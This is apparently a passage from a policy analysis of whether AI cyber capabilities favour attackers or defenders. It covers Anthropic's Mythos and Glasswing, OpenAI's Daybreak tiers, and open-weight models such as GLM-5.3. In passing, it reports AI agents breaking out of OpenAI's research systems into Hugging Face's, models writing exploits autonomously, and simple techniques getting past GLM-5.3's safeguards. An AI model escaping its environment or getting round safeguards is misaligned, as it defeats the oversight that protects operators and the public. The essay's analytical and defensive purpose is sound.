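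The gap lasted about a month, until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model produced working exploits 181 times in a repeat of the Firefox test. It also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a finished exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at writing exploits had concerned them more than its skill at finding bugs, and was a main reason for the limited release. Carlini and colleagues were reporting on about a month of testing, so Anthropic had probably begun testing Mythos Preview around the time it published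 the March assessment.

Carlini and colleagues also reported that nobody had trained the model specifically to write exploits. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at writing patches. If so, a developer can't make a model much better at defense without also making it much better at attack, and the October strategy of improving only the defensive skills would achieve little. The developer can still control who uses the model and which requests its safeguards block.

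A blunter warning had already become public on March 26, when Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Mythos in a publicly searchable data store. According to the draft, the model "presages an upcoming wave of models" that could exploit vulnerabilities "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the same words.

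The sentence describes what the coming models will be able to do, without an estimate of how long defenders would stay behind. It is not a prediction that attackers will win, though it sounds like one out of context. The draft then proposed giving organizations early access so they would have a head start in strengthening their code. Anthropic called the leaked files "early drafts of content considered for publication", so the wording was never its official position. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote more mildly that the short-term advantage "could" go to attackers.

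According to Nolan, the leak happened because the system Anthropic used for its blog made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. Anthropic blamed human error. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability includes poor configuration choices like this one, but searching source code for bugs would not have prevented the leak.

### The argument of April 2026

Carlini and colleagues based their long-run optimism on history, writing that most security tools have helped defenders more than attackers. Their example was the fuzzer, which feeds software huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people worried that attackers would use them to find vulnerabilities faster. "And they did," the paper conceded. But defenders adopted fuzzers too, and projects such as OSS-Fuzz now use them to test important open-source software. Carlini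 and colleagues believed that language models would "eventually" follow the same course.

Anthropic argues that the advantage will go to whichever side can get the most out of AI tools. In the short term this could be attackers, if AI developers release their models carelessly. In the long term it should be defenders, who will direct their resources more efficiently and fix bugs "before new code ever ships". Anthropic expects software as a whole to be safer once security reaches a new equilibrium.

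One example can't show that most tools have favored defenders. Google's 2024 paper instead compared AI to attack toolkits such as Metasploit. A model that both finds bugs and writes exploits partly resembles both kinds of tool, so history is only a weak guide.

The claim that the advantage goes to the side that uses the tools best is close to true by definition. But it implies that the technology does not guarantee a win for defenders, and that the outcome depends on budgets, staff and habits. Schneier thought attackers made better use of the tools in the short term, and IAPS judged that they have stronger incentives to automate their work and fewer barriers to doing so.

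Every developer has to meet the condition about careful release, because attackers need only one capable model without safeguards. Anthropic's own record is mildly encouraging. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes only one misuse case involving its strongest class of models, and that was illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), not a cyberattack. But these are only selected cases that Anthropic caught. Carlini and colleagues themselves wrote that the transitional period "may be tumultuous regardless".

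The argument is most convincing about fixing code before it ships, because a developer can search a program for vulnerabilities before outsiders have a copy. But software stays in use for years while models improve. If a developer checks a program with a 2026 model, an attacker in 2029 can check it again with a 2029 model. The developer's check gives lasting protection only if later models find little that earlier ones missed.

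Firefox is an early and discouraging test case. Opus 4.6 had searched nearly 6,000 of its files by early 2026. Mozilla then tried Mythos Preview and fixed another 271 vulnerabilities in a version released soon afterwards, over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found. Part of the increase may come from a longer or wider search, and a much better tool is likely to produce a jump when it first arrives, so the next few models will be more informative.

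### How far the fuzzer comparison holds

Fuzzing and AI scanning both work best when the people running the tool can also change the code. A company that finds a flaw in its own product can start fixing it immediately, while an outsider has to report it and wait. Anthropic found that companies scanning their own code with one of its public models fixed flaws faster than open-source projects did, because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Even Mozilla struggled at first. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), it has far more resources than many open-source projects, but it had to call in several engineering teams and treat the hundred-odd reports from Opus 4.6 somewhat like an emergency.

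Attackers and defenders are more evenly matched in their ability to run the tool at scale. Anyone can download a fuzzer, but Anthropic could choose who received Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a head start they never had with fuzzers. Defenders also have one cost advantage. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. If a program's maintainers pay for such a search once and fix what they find, all of its users benefit, while rival attackers who don't share their results must each pay for their own. But a spy agency can afford $20,000 far more easily than volunteer maintainers can. In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). At $20,000 each, that would pay for 1,750 such searches if none of it went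 to repairs.

The comparison with fuzzers is weakest for exploits. A fuzzer produces an input that crashes a program, and a defender can start the repair from that input. An attacker still has to work out whether the crash is useful and then build an exploit, which is slow for a person. This extra work made fuzzers less useful to attackers than to defenders, but Mythos Preview can do it.

Mythos Preview also wrote working exploits without human help when given only the public identifier of a known flaw and a reference to the code change that repaired it. Fuzzers cannot work backwards from a fix in this way. The model's ability to do so worsens the problem Microsoft described, that every patch reveals a flaw to attackers. Carlini and colleagues concluded that users must install security updates much sooner, but their comparison omits this difference between the model and fuzzers.

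Unlike fuzzers, AI can also help defenders draft patches, sort bug reports, remove duplicates and move old systems to safer ones. Even an exploit can help a defender by proving that a flaw is serious. Mozilla's engineers told Anthropic that detailed demonstrations of each bug helped them trust its reports. Language models therefore give both sides more than fuzzers did, and the history of fuzzing can't show which side gains more from these added capabilities.

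Checking new code before release does not protect old software that nobody maintains, such as a program that shipped in 2009 and whose maker has since closed. Carlini and colleagues advised companies to plan how they would quickly find the right people if a critical flaw appeared in an application they had acquired but no longer supported. That may work for a large company, but a small utility with an abandoned control system can only replace it, isolate it or accept the risk. War on the Rocks pointed out that most water utilities and hospital networks could not act quickly on what Mythos found even if they had access to it, because they lack the money for security teams and patching systems.

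Fuzzing's record is also less reassuring than it first appears. FFmpeg, which plays and converts video, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in it that every fuzzer had missed. The flaw was not critical. Fuzzers could have helped defenders more than attackers and still left many flaws for the next tool to find.

### What "eventually" commits Anthropic to

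Anthropic has given no date for the new equilibrium. Carlini and colleagues predicted that in it language models will benefit defenders more than attackers, and that the world "will emerge more secure". The first prediction could be true without the second. If AI helped defenders a great deal but also led to much more new software in homes and factories, defenders could gain more than attackers while successful attacks became more common.

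An equilibrium would not necessarily keep losses from growing. Carlini and colleagues thought the previous twenty years had been fairly stable because attacks kept the same basic shape, but Healey and Jain's figures show that losses grew anyway. A new equilibrium would also require some stability, and Carlini and colleagues saw no reason to think that models' cyber abilities would plateau. If each generation of models finds serious flaws that the last one missed, defenders could face one transitional period after another.

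Anthropic also attached a condition to its prediction of a defender advantage in its April 2026 announcement of *Project Glasswing*, the program that gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations: "for cyber defenders to come out ahead, we need to act now". If defenders lost, Anthropic could say that too few of them had acted.

Parts of the prediction are nonetheless testable. In May Anthropic said it hoped for a world where important code is far better hardened and "hacking is far less prevalent". One sign of this would be serious flaws becoming scarcer. Anthropic's prediction also implies fewer attacks, so it would count against the prediction if successful attacks stayed as common as now for years after most defenders had models as good as the attackers'.

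The frequency of attacks can't test Anthropic's prediction of a defender advantage until strong models are widespread. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. IAPS cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones, which gives a similar date counting from April. Attacks in 2026 or 2027 would therefore be weak evidence about the long run. If attacks were still as frequent in the early 2030s, it would be hard to keep attributing them to a transition.

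### The interim period

In its April announcement, Anthropic also expected that defending the world's infrastructure might take years, while AI would advance substantially in months. A head start of 6 to 12 months is too short for work on that scale, and at best lets defenders repair the most widely used software first.

On May 22, in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that progress used to be limited by how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, but was now limited by how quickly they could verify, report and patch them. Some open-source maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to write fixes. Anthropic warned that "this interim period", in which vulnerabilities are found quickly but patched slowly, "presents new risks".

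The May warning explains the danger differently. In April, Carlini and colleagues had linked a short-term advantage for attackers mainly to careless releases. By May, Anthropic had withheld its strongest model from the public for six weeks, yet flaws were still accumulating faster than maintainers could fix them. This backlog becomes dangerous once attackers can use similar models to find the same flaws, no matter who released those models or how carefully. The May account rests on firmer evidence, since Anthropic could see the backlog in its own reports. It also suggests that the transitional period can be considered over once fixes keep up with discoveries.

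Three outside security organizations shared the short-term worry. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP concluded that organizations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws before defenders can patch them.

### Anthropic's position from June to December 2026

Anthropic's stated goal became more ambitious between April and June. In April it hoped to give defenders a "durable advantage", and in June "a permanent advantage", though only "if we're successful". It also wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when its program had about 200 member organizations, including those about to join.

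In August Anthropic said the restricted release had given defenders "a window of time". That month it also joined OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies in signing an open letter warning that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Anthropic meanwhile stopped withholding its strongest models from the public. By November, anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published a month earlier, explains that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, but vetted security teams can apply for fewer restrictions. Careful release, which in April had meant keeping the model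 from the public, now depends on these safeguards withstanding attempts to get around them.

On October 8, Anthropic (2026) launched the Cyber Mission, a long-term program to support defenders. It acknowledged that Project Glasswing's partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, "but we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The program starts with open-source software and critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The comparison with fuzzers works badly in these areas because open-source maintainers are short of time and infrastructure operators can't easily replace old equipment. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) introduced the story with the quotation "Hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". This shows that six months of early access for selected organizations had not ended the dangerous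 transition, though it doesn't refute the prediction that defenders will have the advantage in the long run.

Anthropic (2026) applied the same reasoning to cryptography in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies defended this kind of testing by arguing that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". They withheld their methods and noted that labs outside the United States are also doing research. Because the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, organizations have to move to newer "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

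In April, Carlini and colleagues held up the post-quantum cryptography standards as a model of early preparation. The US standards agency NIST began work on them in 2016, when the quantum computers they guard against were probably more than a decade away. Ten years later, Anthropic and OpenAI had still not finished moving their own systems to the standards, and they were bringing their target for finishing forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Hospitals and water utilities have less money and expertise, so they will likely take considerably longer.

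## OpenAI's case for wide defensive access, and the dispute over who gets the strongest models

OpenAI treats a defender advantage as something AI companies have to build, mainly by giving strong models to as many trustworthy defenders as possible. In April 2026 this position put OpenAI at odds with Anthropic, which had just limited its strongest model to about 50 organizations. By October the two companies were running similar programs, and a Chinese company had released a publicly downloadable model with some of the same abilities.

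### A goal rather than a forecast

OpenAI described its approach in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025). On capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden answer to retrieve, GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended remote systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants.

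OpenAI called its work a "long-term investment in giving defenders an advantage", which is a goal rather than a prediction that defenders will win. A goal can't be proved wrong like a forecast, but it is possible to check whether the measures taken to reach it work. Google had argued from the causes of the defender's dilemma, and Anthropic from the history of security tools. OpenAI started from dual use, the fact that the same capabilities can help both attackers and defenders. It treated the outcome as depending partly on how a developer trains a model, who may use it, and how closely the developer monitors that use.

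OpenAI admitted that no system can fully prevent misuse without severely limiting defenders. A rule that stops a criminal from getting an exploit also stops a hospital's security tester who sends the same request. OpenAI proposed trusted access, which gives vetted security workers models that the public can't use, or fewer restrictions than the public gets. The company can then judge the person as well as the request. In December it was still deciding which capabilities to offer widely and which to restrict. It also expected that attackers might be able to misuse any company's frontier model, so its own precautions could never be enough to secure defenders' advantage.

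### The April 2026 action plan

OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber program in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a limited set of organizations got more permissive models. On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It objected to letting anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and promised clear, objective criteria instead. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

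OpenAI was more cautious in practice than in its language. On the same day, it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses fewer security requests and can look for flaws in compiled software without the source code. At first, only vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers could use it. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) treated this as the same kind of guarded release that Anthropic had made a week earlier.

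OpenAI gave its full argument on April 29 in *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), an action plan for what it called democratizing cyber defense. It expected advanced cyber capabilities to spread around the world whatever American companies did, and it thought criminals could already do real harm with mid-tier models. Limiting strong models to "a very small number of approved partners", it argued, would therefore hold back defenders without stopping attackers. OpenAI wanted to use the temporary American lead to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers could adapt, an approach it called "controlled acceleration", with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful models.

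If attackers can do well with mid-tier models, defenders may be able to as well, and access to the strongest model would then matter less than OpenAI suggested. The strongest model matters most for finding flaws that weaker models miss, and for those flaws it is also more important to keep the model from attackers.

How much each additional defender helps depends on the work. A few organizations can protect everyone who uses the same software, and Glasswing's first members were mostly organizations of this kind. If a browser's maker finds and fixes a flaw, a dentist's office benefits without using an AI model itself. But the browser's maker can't find the dentist's forgotten accounts or badly configured server. Someone has to examine that particular network, and there are millions like it. Anthropic's narrow program suited shared software, while OpenAI's wide one was better suited to everything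 else, so the two policies address partly different problems.

Wide access also gives attackers more accounts to steal or obtain by fraud. If attackers got one approved account in a thousand, a program with 50 accounts would probably lose none, while a program with 5,000 would lose about five. OpenAI answered that it could monitor how people used the models and then cut quotas, demand new proof of identity or remove access. These controls limit the damage only if the company notices the misuse in time.

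OpenAI acknowledged in the plan that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't run such models themselves. It intended to reach them through intermediaries, including security vendors and programs supported by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. For these organizations, democratized access means an intermediary uses the model for them, much as Google wanted to build AI into products people already have. OpenAI also said people send ChatGPT over 15 million messages a month asking whether something is a scam. The figure shows demand for advice, but not how often the advice was right or prevented a loss.

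OpenAI ended by saying it was confident that AI can shift the balance toward defense, and that the United States and its allies could gain a lasting advantage if they moved "quickly and responsibly". This is a conditional claim about the long run, like Google's and Anthropic's. The recommended policy would also bring OpenAI more customers.

### Brockman's reasons for optimism

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the company's fullest account of why AI may favor defense in *The Defender's Window*, an essay written around August 2026. He wrote it after AI agents broke out of OpenAI's research systems and into those of another company, Hugging Face. The title refers to the limited time defenders have to fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable AI. Brockman thought that time would last only months, because other companies had released open-weight models whose cyber capabilities were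 a few months behind the best.

Brockman wrote that, in the long run, AI "may" change the economics of security in ways that fundamentally favor defenders. One reason was that AI makes it much cheaper to find, rank and fix old flaws. Another was that OpenAI had started training models to write "superhumanly secure code". He also expected AI to produce mathematical proofs that software is secure, which had been too laborious for people to do on a large scale.

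#### Cheap repair

To illustrate the first reason, Brockman asked ChatGPT, running the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, to assess his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 issues, including an insecure version of a common code library, some unencrypted traffic, and settings that didn't stop other people from forging email from the site's address. ChatGPT then spent an hour fixing the issues. It changed settings in his hosting provider's control panel, removed the library, moved the site to another host and began a gradual rollout of email protection.

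The example shows that a public model could carry out a whole repair, from discovery to deployment, with little help from the owner. It also supports Google's hope that AI can supply missing expertise, since Brockman wrote that he wouldn't have known offhand how to configure many of the settings correctly.

Brockman's result is much weaker evidence about companies. His site was simple, with fixed pages and a single owner who could approve any change at once. A hospital that moved its patient records to a new host within an hour would risk stopping treatment, and it would first need agreement from several departments and suppliers. Brockman also thought many of the 13 issues probably weren't exploitable on their own. He did not compare the result with those of an ordinary security scanner, a human specialist or a later check for anything the model had missed, and nobody tested whether the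 repairs made an attack harder.

An attacker could have found some of the same issues, because email settings and a page's code library are visible from outside. The owner's advantage was access to the control panel, where the fixes had to be made, but that access helps only owners who act. Brockman accepted that attackers with AI would soon find longstanding flaws in many systems, and told companies to hurry. He also warned against just producing more findings for people to check, the problem that Glasswing's partners and open-source maintainers had run into.

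#### Secure code and proofs

Training models to write secure code is much less dual-use than training them to find bugs, because an attacker gains nothing when a target's code is sound. OpenAI's stated goal was to eliminate some classes of vulnerability from newly written code, but Brockman described training that had only begun, and he gave no figures. The effect on the total number of serious flaws would depend on how many AI-written programs contain compared with similar programs by people, and on how much more software people produce with AI. If AI halves the number of flaws per program and triples the number of programs, the total rises by half. Secure new code would also not fix old software or stop attackers from using stolen passwords, and leaked credentials were part of the Hugging Face incident.

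Formal verification could go further by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise written description of what it should do. The proof covers every input the specification allows, while a test tries only particular inputs. For the file-transfer program described earlier, which let outsiders read files without a password, a specification could state that the program never sends a file unless the request carries a valid password. If the code contains the flaw, no valid proof exists, and the programmer learns this before release.

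The main weakness in Anthropic's hope that developers will fix code before it ships is that a later model may find flaws an earlier one missed. Formal proofs address this, since even a better model can't find an exception to a correct proof. The programmer also doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a small, separate program can check each step. This makes formal proof Brockman's best argument for a lasting advantage for defenders.

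Its limits come from the specification and the assumptions behind it. The proof about passwords would still hold if a thief logged in with a stolen password. It would not cover a rule the programmer forgot to write down, such as one against revealing file names. It may also assume that the processor and operating system behave correctly. Someone must decide what "secure" means for each program, which is hard for a large hospital system whose requirements nobody has fully written down. Models' growing skill at proving theorems removes a lot of the work of writing proofs, but not the work of deciding what to prove. The first big gains are therefore likely in small, widely used components with clear rules, such as encryption libraries.

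#### What the window requires

Brockman claimed that companies can make the internet "more secure than it has ever been" if they act decisively. He listed ten steps, including assessing exposed systems immediately, working through backlogs of flaws, checking every code change with AI and practicing investigations before an attack. He thought every organization would need to automate much of its security in the coming months.

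This condition is hard to meet because most of the steps assume that an organization has a security team, engineers who can change the software and managers willing to pay. For handling alerts, Brockman himself advised starting with read-only scans and giving the AI more freedom as confidence grows, which is sensible but slow. An organization that takes a year to do this safely will finish after the window he described has closed.

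### Who gets access, and to what

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to give defenders a head start by controlling who can use their models' strongest cyber skills. They changed their access terms several times in 2026. The main programs were as follows.

| Program or tier | Who can get in | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue (August) | Approved individuals and organizations | GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards |
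| OpenAI, Daybreak Red (August) | Approved individuals and organizations doing advanced research or authorized attack testing | GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for this work |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing (April) | About 50 selected organizations, then about 150 more | Claude Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic, Defense Access (October) | Verified individuals and organizations | Claude models, including Mythos, with fewer blocks on defensive work |
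| Anthropic, Red Team Access (October) | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Also penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access (October) | Organizations, up to 25 users each, reviewed with the US government | Also attack testing of critical systems such as power grids |

#### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI gradually moved Trusted Access into a larger program called Daybreak. In June it added a partner scheme that lets vetted security companies use its models to protect their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI introduced the two tiers, Blue and Red, on August 10 in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Blue is meant for most defenders, who review code, analyze malware or respond to intrusions. Red is for people who need to build exploits or attack systems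 with permission.

The tiers differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI wrote a set of requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack, and measured how often each model complied. GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards complied with 1.5% of the requests, the Blue version with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber with 95.0%. The previous cyber model complied with 57.3%. Blue members therefore get almost no more help with this kind of work than the public does. How widely OpenAI shares its strongest attack capabilities depends on how many people it admits to Red.

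The compliance figures measure how often the models comply with requests, not how well they do the work. On one of OpenAI's tests of finding and reporting flaws, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributed this to the Cyber model's shorter, less detailed reports. A defender who mainly wants to find flaws may therefore lose little by staying in Blue.

OpenAI checks members' identities, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is lawful. From September 1 it also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key. It recommended running the models in isolated environments, because a model with fewer safeguards could do harm by mistake as well as when a user intends it.

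#### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing with 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. All of them could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code, test compiled programs and attack their own systems. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organizations and asked partners to share what they learned as far as they could.

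In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). The expansion brought in more organizations that run critical systems, as distinct from those that write the software, but the program still included only a small share of either group.

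Anthropic intended Glasswing to be temporary. It said in April that it wanted users eventually to deploy models of this class at scale, once it had better safeguards. In its action plan, OpenAI objected to treating models as too dangerous for wide defensive use, but Anthropic's position was only that wide use should wait.

In August Anthropic began building Mythos 5 into security products whose users can't prompt the model and receive only a specific output, such as an alert or a suggested patch. Anthropic considered this much less risky than direct access, because users can't ask the model for an exploit. The approach suits small organizations well but leaves out independent researchers, whose work involves asking questions that no product designer anticipated.

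#### The three tiers of October 2026

On October 6 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered one level of reduced restrictions on less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Defense Access is open to individuals with a paid plan, such as volunteer maintainers and bug bounty hunters, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications in two days. Decisions on Red Team Access take at least two weeks, and applicants must provide evidence of professional work. A small testing firm, for example, must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide a recent report or client reference. Specialized Access has no target decision time, because Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into this tier.

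Published criteria like these partly address OpenAI's complaint about arbitrary selection. But Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an applicant to hand over access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Such judgments are harder to reduce to a checklist, and applicants in some countries may fail for reasons unrelated to their skill or honesty.

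Another difficulty is that the security requirements exclude the organizations with the weakest security until they improve it or hire someone who already qualifies. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login methods and bans long-lived access keys. These rules make it harder for an attacker to steal an approved account, and a company would be reckless to leave them out.

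### How far the two companies have converged

By June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the leading developers as converging on selective access. The later changes support this description. Both companies offer the public a model with safeguards, loosen the safeguards for verified defenders, and reserve the most dangerous work for a smaller group. Both also reach other organizations through security vendors.

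OpenAI moved toward Anthropic's position as its own models became more capable. On September 1 it said it would soon release Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but would limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Four months earlier, OpenAI had argued in its action plan against restricting such capabilities to a few selected organizations. The plan had also called for stricter controls on stronger models, so the limits on Astra follow one of its principles at the expense of another, wide access. Anthropic moved toward wider access, from 50 chosen organizations to a program in which any qualified defender can apply.

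OpenAI and Anthropic still differ over access for individuals. OpenAI lets approved individuals apply for Red, while Anthropic limits exploit development to organizations and caps the number of users. Independent researchers can make important discoveries, but they are harder to vet and have no employer to supervise their work. Anthropic also involves the US government in every decision about its top tier, whereas OpenAI's August terms for Daybreak described no government review.

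Selective access also gives these companies commercial power. A security vendor with early access to a model can sell a better product than a rival without it, and the model's developer may sell competing security products. The "kingmakers" label refers to this power. Clear criteria for access reduce the problem, but the developer still writes them and can change them.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has shown that its approach protects defenders better. April 2026 offered a rough comparison. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made unusually large jumps in cyber capability that month. Anthropic restricted its model to selected organizations, whereas OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and gave verified defenders more freedom. A good test would compare how many serious flaws each group of defenders fixed and how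 many attacks each model assisted, but many organizations had access to both models, so the effects would be hard to separate.

### Lost access in August 2026

Several security researchers lost their Trusted Access in August, which OpenAI attributed to a technical error. Five said OpenAI had revoked their access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, which summarizes reporting by TechCrunch. OpenAI told one of them that it was "an issue on our end", but some reports presented the loss as a crackdown by the company.

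Users gave similar accounts on OpenAI's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). One wrote that support staff had confirmed a technical issue and asked for a new identity check, which found the user ineligible. Staff said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Another user reported losing access on August 19.

These accounts support the claim that people lost access, but not that OpenAI meant to remove them. They also show a weakness in automated vetting, which OpenAI favored because it is more objective than manual selection and can handle thousands of applicants. If the system makes a mistake and no employee can overrule it, a legitimate defender has no way to regain access. A few complaints can't establish how common this was, but even a short interruption could be serious for a team investigating an intrusion.

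### The case for open release

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can't lose access in this way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists other benefits: an organization can keep its data private, adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for computing power. A hospital could search confidential code without sending it to an AI company, and a tester wouldn't have to reword requests to get past a safeguard.

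Meta was the most prominent American advocate of open release. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that open models would be safer because many people could examine them. He also expected that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold off smaller bad actors. He thought keeping models closed would do little to stop hostile states, which could steal them.

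The argument about computing power is strongest where defenders can use that power to protect themselves, as when a large company searches its own code more thoroughly than any criminal could, and weak for a water utility whose equipment nobody can patch. Large institutions may also use their computing power to protect themselves and leave smaller ones exposed.

Meta qualified its position in 2025. Its February risk framework allowed for withholding a model that could enable severe cyberattacks, and in July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it released openly. The 2025 risk framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, treated major cyberattacks as a misuse to prevent, which is a safeguards policy rather than a position on whether AI favors defenders. These statements all predate Mythos Preview, so they don't show what either company now thinks about openly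 releasing a model like it.

### Why open-weight models limit every head start

A developer can monitor a closed model and ban users who abuse it. Once the developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and the developer can't withdraw them. A head start based on restricted access therefore ends when someone releases an open-weight model of similar ability.

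In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) of the research group Epoch AI compared models on Epoch's index of cyber capability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had measured a lag of four to seven months, using the older GLM-5.2 and different tests. Its estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months.

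The two groups measured different things, so these figures don't show that the gap shrank and then grew again. In AISI's own tests, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short problems but was nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. AISI considered the comparison on long attacks weaker because it used fewer tests and because a model may fail a long attack through poor planning rather than a lack of cyber skill.

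A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores nearly tripled between August and November 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Defenders with the newest models may keep an advantage over attackers with open ones for as long as both keep improving, but they can't keep exclusive access to any given level of ability for long.

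GLM-5.3 ended one such period. On September 29, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. It also reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, but outside evidence supports its central concern. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to exploit Firefox flaws whose fixes Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

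If the six-to-seven-month lag runs from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model matched the closed models of January or February, which came slightly before Mythos Preview. It may therefore have been somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview overall but still strong enough to do the work that had worried Anthropic, since an attacker doesn't need a model that scores as well on every test.

The head start was short in practice. Glasswing's first members had about four months between the announcement in April and GLM-5.3's release, and the organizations that joined in June had less than three. Defenders who first got Mythos models through the October tiers had no exclusive period, although their models were newer and probably better than GLM-5.3. This supports OpenAI's point that a slow expansion wastes the lead. It doesn't prove that wider access in April would have been better, because that might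 also have given attackers the skills sooner.

Z.ai had its own tiered program that gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai released the model openly within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic can make their vetting stricter, but that has no effect on someone who has downloaded another company's model.

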